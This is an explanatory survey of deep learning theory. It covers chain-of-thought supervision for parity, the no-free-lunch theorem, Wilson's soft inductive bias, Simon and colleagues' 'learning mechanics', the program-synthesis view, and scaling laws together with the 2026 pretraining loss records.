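Language models often learn from text that works through a problem before giving the answer, known as chain of thought. For parity, the worked steps can multiply the hidden bits in pairs. If the hidden bits are x₁, x₃, x₄ and x₈, the training text supplies three further values after the input:

b₉ = x₁x₃, b₁₀ = x₄x₈, b₁₁ = b₉b₁₀

*Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes how labeling every step of a solution, with a loss on each, turns one hard problem into many easy ones. If the answer depends on 16 hidden bits out of 50, there are about 5 trillion possible subsets. The worked solution has 15 steps, and each is the product of two earlier values, so each has at most 2,016 candidates. By the variance argument, the gradient for each step carries far more information about its target than the gradient for the final answer alone.

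*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) gave an early proof that transformers can learn the parity of a hidden subset of bits when trained with intermediate steps. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with such steps can train a one-layer transformer to tell whether a string contains an even number of b's. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning the parity of all the input bits with intermediate steps than without them.

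*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from worked steps, then learn to give the answer directly as training removes the steps one by one. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a similar curriculum with several layers. The finished network computes the parity without writing out the steps, so the difficulty was in finding the right weights from the labels alone. Both proofs use nonlinear functions well suited to parity, which makes them weaker evidence about ordinary transformers.

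None of this contradicts the lower bounds, because the data are different. Whoever writes the first step must already know that x₁ and x₃ must be combined, so the text contains that information. This is the same remedy as labelling the slope of each line.

### Why the explanation has to mention the task

A network with 75 hidden ReLUs can represent any parity of 50 bits, but gradient descent can't find the weights in practice. If the network and the optimiser were enough to explain success, training would work on parity too. Furman and colleagues conclude that "any explanation which works for arbitrary targets is insufficient". A complete explanation must include a property that natural tasks have and parity lacks. Furman and colleagues cite work by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz on one candidate, the correlation between intermediate results and the final answer. This correlation also helps networks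 learn the Random Hierarchy Model and staircase functions.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, is a more general argument that learners need assumptions about the task. Suppose there are eight possible inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a learner has seen the labels of six. The other two labels can take four combinations. If all labellings are equally likely, any prediction gets one of the two right on average, whatever the learner saw. The same reasoning applies to any number of inputs, so no learner beats guessing on unseen inputs, averaged over all possible targets.

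*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that this average is irrelevant in practice. Almost all labellings are complex, like the random functions described earlier, but real tasks come from the tiny minority with short descriptions. A general preference for simple answers is enough to learn these tasks, without a separate assumption for each one. This is consistent with the simplicity bias that researchers have measured in random networks.

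Gradient descent can fail to learn even a simple function. A parity of 50 inputs takes only 50 bits to specify, and a cryptographic function is a short rule plus a key. A learner with unlimited computing time that tried short descriptions first would find the parity from about 60 examples. Gradient descent also needs partial answers to reduce the loss.

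## Is there one explanation, and is there still a mystery?

Parity is a short rule that a small network can represent, but gradient descent can't find it. Any general account of deep learning has to explain why gradient descent can still learn from photographs and text. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that existing theory explains why networks generalise. Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and their co-authors expect a theory of training that resembles physics. Other researchers think training is a search for short programs, and sceptics doubt any compact theory exists.

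### A flexible model with a soft preference

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that overparameterisation, benign overfitting and double descent need no new theory. Wilson recommends using a model that can express almost anything and giving it a soft inductive bias, the paper's term for a mild preference for simple solutions among those that fit. The traditional way to prevent overfitting is instead to limit what the model can express.

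Wilson's running example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J, penalty = Σ γ^j w_j² with γ > 1

Suppose J is 15 and the only data are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). Infinitely many of these polynomials pass through both. With γ = 10, the one with the smallest penalty has weights of 0.9 on x, 0.09 on x², 0.009 on x³ and so on. With equal penalties (γ = 1), each of the 15 powers gets a weight of 1/15.

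| Function | Value at x = ½ | Value at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Degree 15, penalty rising tenfold per power | 0.47 | 2.25 |
| Degree 15, equal penalties | 0.07 | 4,369 |

Both polynomials have 16 weights and fit the data exactly, so counting weights can't explain why one stays close to the line and the other doesn't. If further data followed a curve, the first polynomial could still fit it using its higher powers.

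Wilson shows that a degree-150 polynomial with this kind of penalty can follow structured data sensibly and also fit pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels were repeated with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses a fixed kernel, the Gaussian process fitted the wrong labels perfectly and still predicted reasonably well. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can memorise noise and still generalise.

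The same idea applies to architecture. Wilson cites work on molecules in which a soft preference for rotational symmetry did about as well as building the symmetry in, and much better when the data were only approximately symmetric. Another cited study found that trained vision transformers can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks, because sampling artefacts disrupt the convolutional networks' built-in symmetry.

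Wilson relies on the compression bounds described earlier for a formal guarantee. To apply them, one trains a network "using any optimizer", then measures its training error and the size of its compressed file. The argument therefore takes successful training as given. Simon and colleagues accept the general principle but object that it doesn't explain how the preference for simple functions arises or why gradient methods are enough to train the network.

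A preference for short descriptions would lead a learner to the parity rule, but gradient descent doesn't find it. Wilson's argument removes much of the mystery about why a simple solution predicts well, but it doesn't explain why training reaches one. Wilson doesn't claim that it does, and names representation learning and mode connectivity among the features that still set deep learning apart.

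### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory that starts from the equations of training and predicts what experiments measure. A rigorous guarantee that the error is below 16% would not satisfy them if the measured error is 3%. The theory should cover the training process, the internal features and the final weights together. It should also be simple enough to give insight, be useful to engineers, and come with a clear account of where it stops working.

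Simon and colleagues call this theory learning mechanics, by analogy with physics, where the gas law predicts pressure without tracking individual molecules. Learning mechanics would likewise predict averages over many weights and examples rather than explain each weight. They think this is feasible because researchers can record every weight and gradient, so the obstacle is complexity, not missing information. They give five lines of evidence, each of which leads to open questions.

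| Line of evidence | Example | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases have exact solutions | Deep linear networks, kernel methods | Is there a solvable model that is nonlinear in both its inputs and its weights? |
| Limits simplify training | Infinite width | Are practical networks approximations to infinite ones? |
| Averages obey simple laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | What sets the exponents, and why does sharpness rise? |
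| Theory can separate training settings | Learning rates that carry over from small models to large ones | Can theory remove the need to tune any of them? |
| Different systems behave alike | Similar features in different architectures | How should researchers measure similarity? |

Neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020, is a good example of a simple law. Late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer gives nearly the same output for all images of one class. The class averages spread out as evenly as possible around their common centre. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with ten, any two are about 96 degrees apart as seen from the centre. Theorists later showed, under simplifying assumptions, that this arrangement minimizes cross-entropy loss with a little weight decay.

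Theory has also successfully described how the learning rate should change with batch size. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps leaves SGD on nearly the same path. For Adam, theory suggests scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs only twice the learning rate.

The evidence that different systems behave alike is more mixed. Image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. Some studies found that language and vision models represent things more similarly as they improve, but newer work shows that this finding depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

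Simon and colleagues' remaining open questions are broader: what a theory of natural data would look like, whether training minimises some measure of a function's complexity, how to define a feature, and what makes a good optimiser. These are close to the questions this subject began with, so the five lines of evidence support the claim that a theory is possible better than the claim that one is near.

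One reviewer similarly found the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one, because the field has mostly explained known phenomena after the fact. The reviewer accepted the scaling rule µP as an exception but said engineers could have found such rules by experiment or with toy models. The reviewer also reported that engineers had not found academic theory useful for language models, and objected that learning mechanics doesn't try to identify the algorithm inside any particular network, so even complete success would leave much of deep learning unexplained.

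Simon disputes the charge of uselessness. In an interview with Imbue, which funds his research, he said that developers used µP widely in the GPT-4 and GPT-5 period and that its ideas are now part of how people scale up models. Both sides agree that tuning settings on small models is the main practical success so far.

### Learning as a search for short programs

Another account, popular among researchers who study how networks work internally, starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It gives every possible program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 20-bit program counts about a billion times as much as a 50-bit one. It then discards every program that contradicts the data and predicts by a weighted vote among the rest.

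This works well for any data that a program can generate. If a K-bit program produces the sequence, the predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). Its total loss over all symbols is therefore at most K bits, however long the sequence is. With K = 1,000 and a million symbols, the average loss is at most 0.001 bits per symbol.

No computer can carry out the procedure, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general method can identify them all. Even a version restricted to 1,000-bit programs would have to search about 10^301 of them. One proposal, called tractable program synthesis, is that deep learning does something similar with a manageable amount of computation, by finding simple algorithms built from reusable parts.

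Their evidence comes from inside trained networks. The transformer that learned modular addition replaced memorised answers with a trigonometric method, and the car detector in InceptionV1 combined detectors for windows and wheels. Language models contain induction heads, attention mechanisms that find where the current token appeared earlier and copy what followed it. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form abruptly during training, just as the model becomes much better at using its context. These cases show that networks can learn algorithms, but researchers chose these cases partly because they could be deciphered.

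Supporters admit two large gaps. One is that nobody has defined what a program is in a continuous weight space. People designed ordinary computers to have instructions and subroutines, but a network has only weights. A lookup table is also a program, so the definition has to count a memorising network as a long program and the trigonometric method as a short one. It should also treat the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the two-weight network as the same program. Some supporters hope that singular learning theory can provide the definition, since it measures how precisely the weights have to be set.

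The other gap is how a local search finds such programs. Changing one character of ordinary code usually breaks it, so a search can't improve it gradually. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position, so it must pass through partial programs that already lower the loss. Staircase functions show how this can happen in a simple setting, but there is no general theory.

One reader of the proposal also objected that "program synthesis" has for decades meant searching restricted sets of programs with logic solvers or random sampling. The reader found the central claim almost obvious, asking what else networks could be doing besides searching for fairly simple solutions built from parts. The reader expected networks to resemble evolved organisms, which are modular in many ways but have a lot of tangled connections, rather than to find the simplest program. Supporters reply that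 the claim is worth stating because many researchers still describe networks as shallow pattern matchers.

The results on parity and cryptography are a more serious difficulty. Both kinds of function have short programs that gradient descent fails to find, so training can't be a search through all short programs. It must favour some subset of them, and unless someone can describe that subset without referring to what training finds, calling its members "tractable" only restates that training works.

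### Why there might be no compact theory

Simon and colleagues also report why some people expect no such theory. Competent researchers have tried for decades without producing one, and the networks that theorists understand are far simpler than language models. Some sceptics add that what the field really needs is a theory of data. A network that recognises dogs has learned thousands of details about fur, ears and posture, and there may be no description of them much shorter than the network itself.

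Simon and colleagues answer that large networks have only recently been available to study, that partial theories can be useful, and that a theory of data would be part of learning mechanics. They concede that nobody can write a formula for telling dogs from cats. But averages can follow simple laws even when the details are complicated, as the gas law shows. Scaling laws are the best place to test whether deep learning has such laws.

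### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law relates a model's loss on new text to its size and its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this form in 2022 to more than 400 language models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with loss in natural-log units per token.

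The formula implied that the largest models of the time were too big for their training data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights. The team used a similar amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights, on more than four times as many tokens.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
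| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher, and it did better on most other tests. The largest model in the fit had about 16 billion weights, so the prediction went beyond the range of the data. Sceptics have to accept that at least one important average follows a compact law.

However, the five constants came from curve fitting, not theory, and they are less certain than they look. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published plot and obtained α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The model-size exponent, α, barely changed, but the data exponent, β, rose by about a third. Anyone trying to derive the exponents needs to know which values are right.

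### Where the exponents might come from

Sharma and Kaplan proposed that the exponent for model size is α ≈ 4/d, where d is the data's intrinsic dimension. An exponent of 0.34 would imply a dimension of about 12. An earlier study of language models, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, used a formula without the constant E and found an exponent of 0.076, which would imply a dimension of about 53. The implied dimension therefore depends heavily on how one fits the curve.

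Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, and that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). A network with room for n skills learns the n most common ones. The loss from all the others adds up to about

n^(−a)/a

so the exponent for model size is a. If data are the limit, a skill must appear some minimum number of times in the D training examples. The number of skills learned then grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the exponent for data is a/(1+a).

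This links the two exponents, so we can check it against the fits. With a = 0.34, the exponent for data should be about 0.25, fairly close to the original fit of 0.28. With the corrected values, a = 0.35 predicts 0.26, well below the 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues found. The skills model may still describe part of what happens, but the corrected fit counts against this simple version.

The theory of Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to a real derivation because it takes its exponents from statistics of the text. Simon and colleagues cite it as progress but say that no theory can yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings. The exponents may depend on the architecture and optimiser as well as the data.

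### The loss record of 2026

In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) added evidence about loss in the largest models by publishing OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. It also proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Pachocki describes this as training a compressor, because a good predictor is also a good compressor. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store, so tokens it predicts with higher probability take fewer bits.

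*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. The models were tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. Two straight lines fitted to the loss show it falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and takes less than eight months at the new one.

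If computation grew at a steady rate, a scaling law with fixed constants would lead us to expect the opposite. In the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, multiplying Chinchilla's weights and tokens by ten lowers the loss by 0.12, and a second tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.06. For the loss to fall faster, computation has to grow faster or the training methods and data have to improve. Scaling laws assume that the methods and data stay fixed, so the record doesn't refute them, but we could not have used them to predict the change.

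The acceleration may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in a model code-named Spud that appeared around March 2026. Later models could use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. On this view, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and the rate should slow again. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the default explanation that any alternative must improve on.

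The measurements have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If a new tokeniser splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even though the model predicts the code equally well. Without a correction, such a change would hide progress in the early years and exaggerate the later acceleration. The test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

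Loss also leaves out a large part of what models can do. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the progress in those years came from later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar record for Anthropic, where loss also falls over time. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A theory that derived every exponent in the scaling law would still leave this unexplained.
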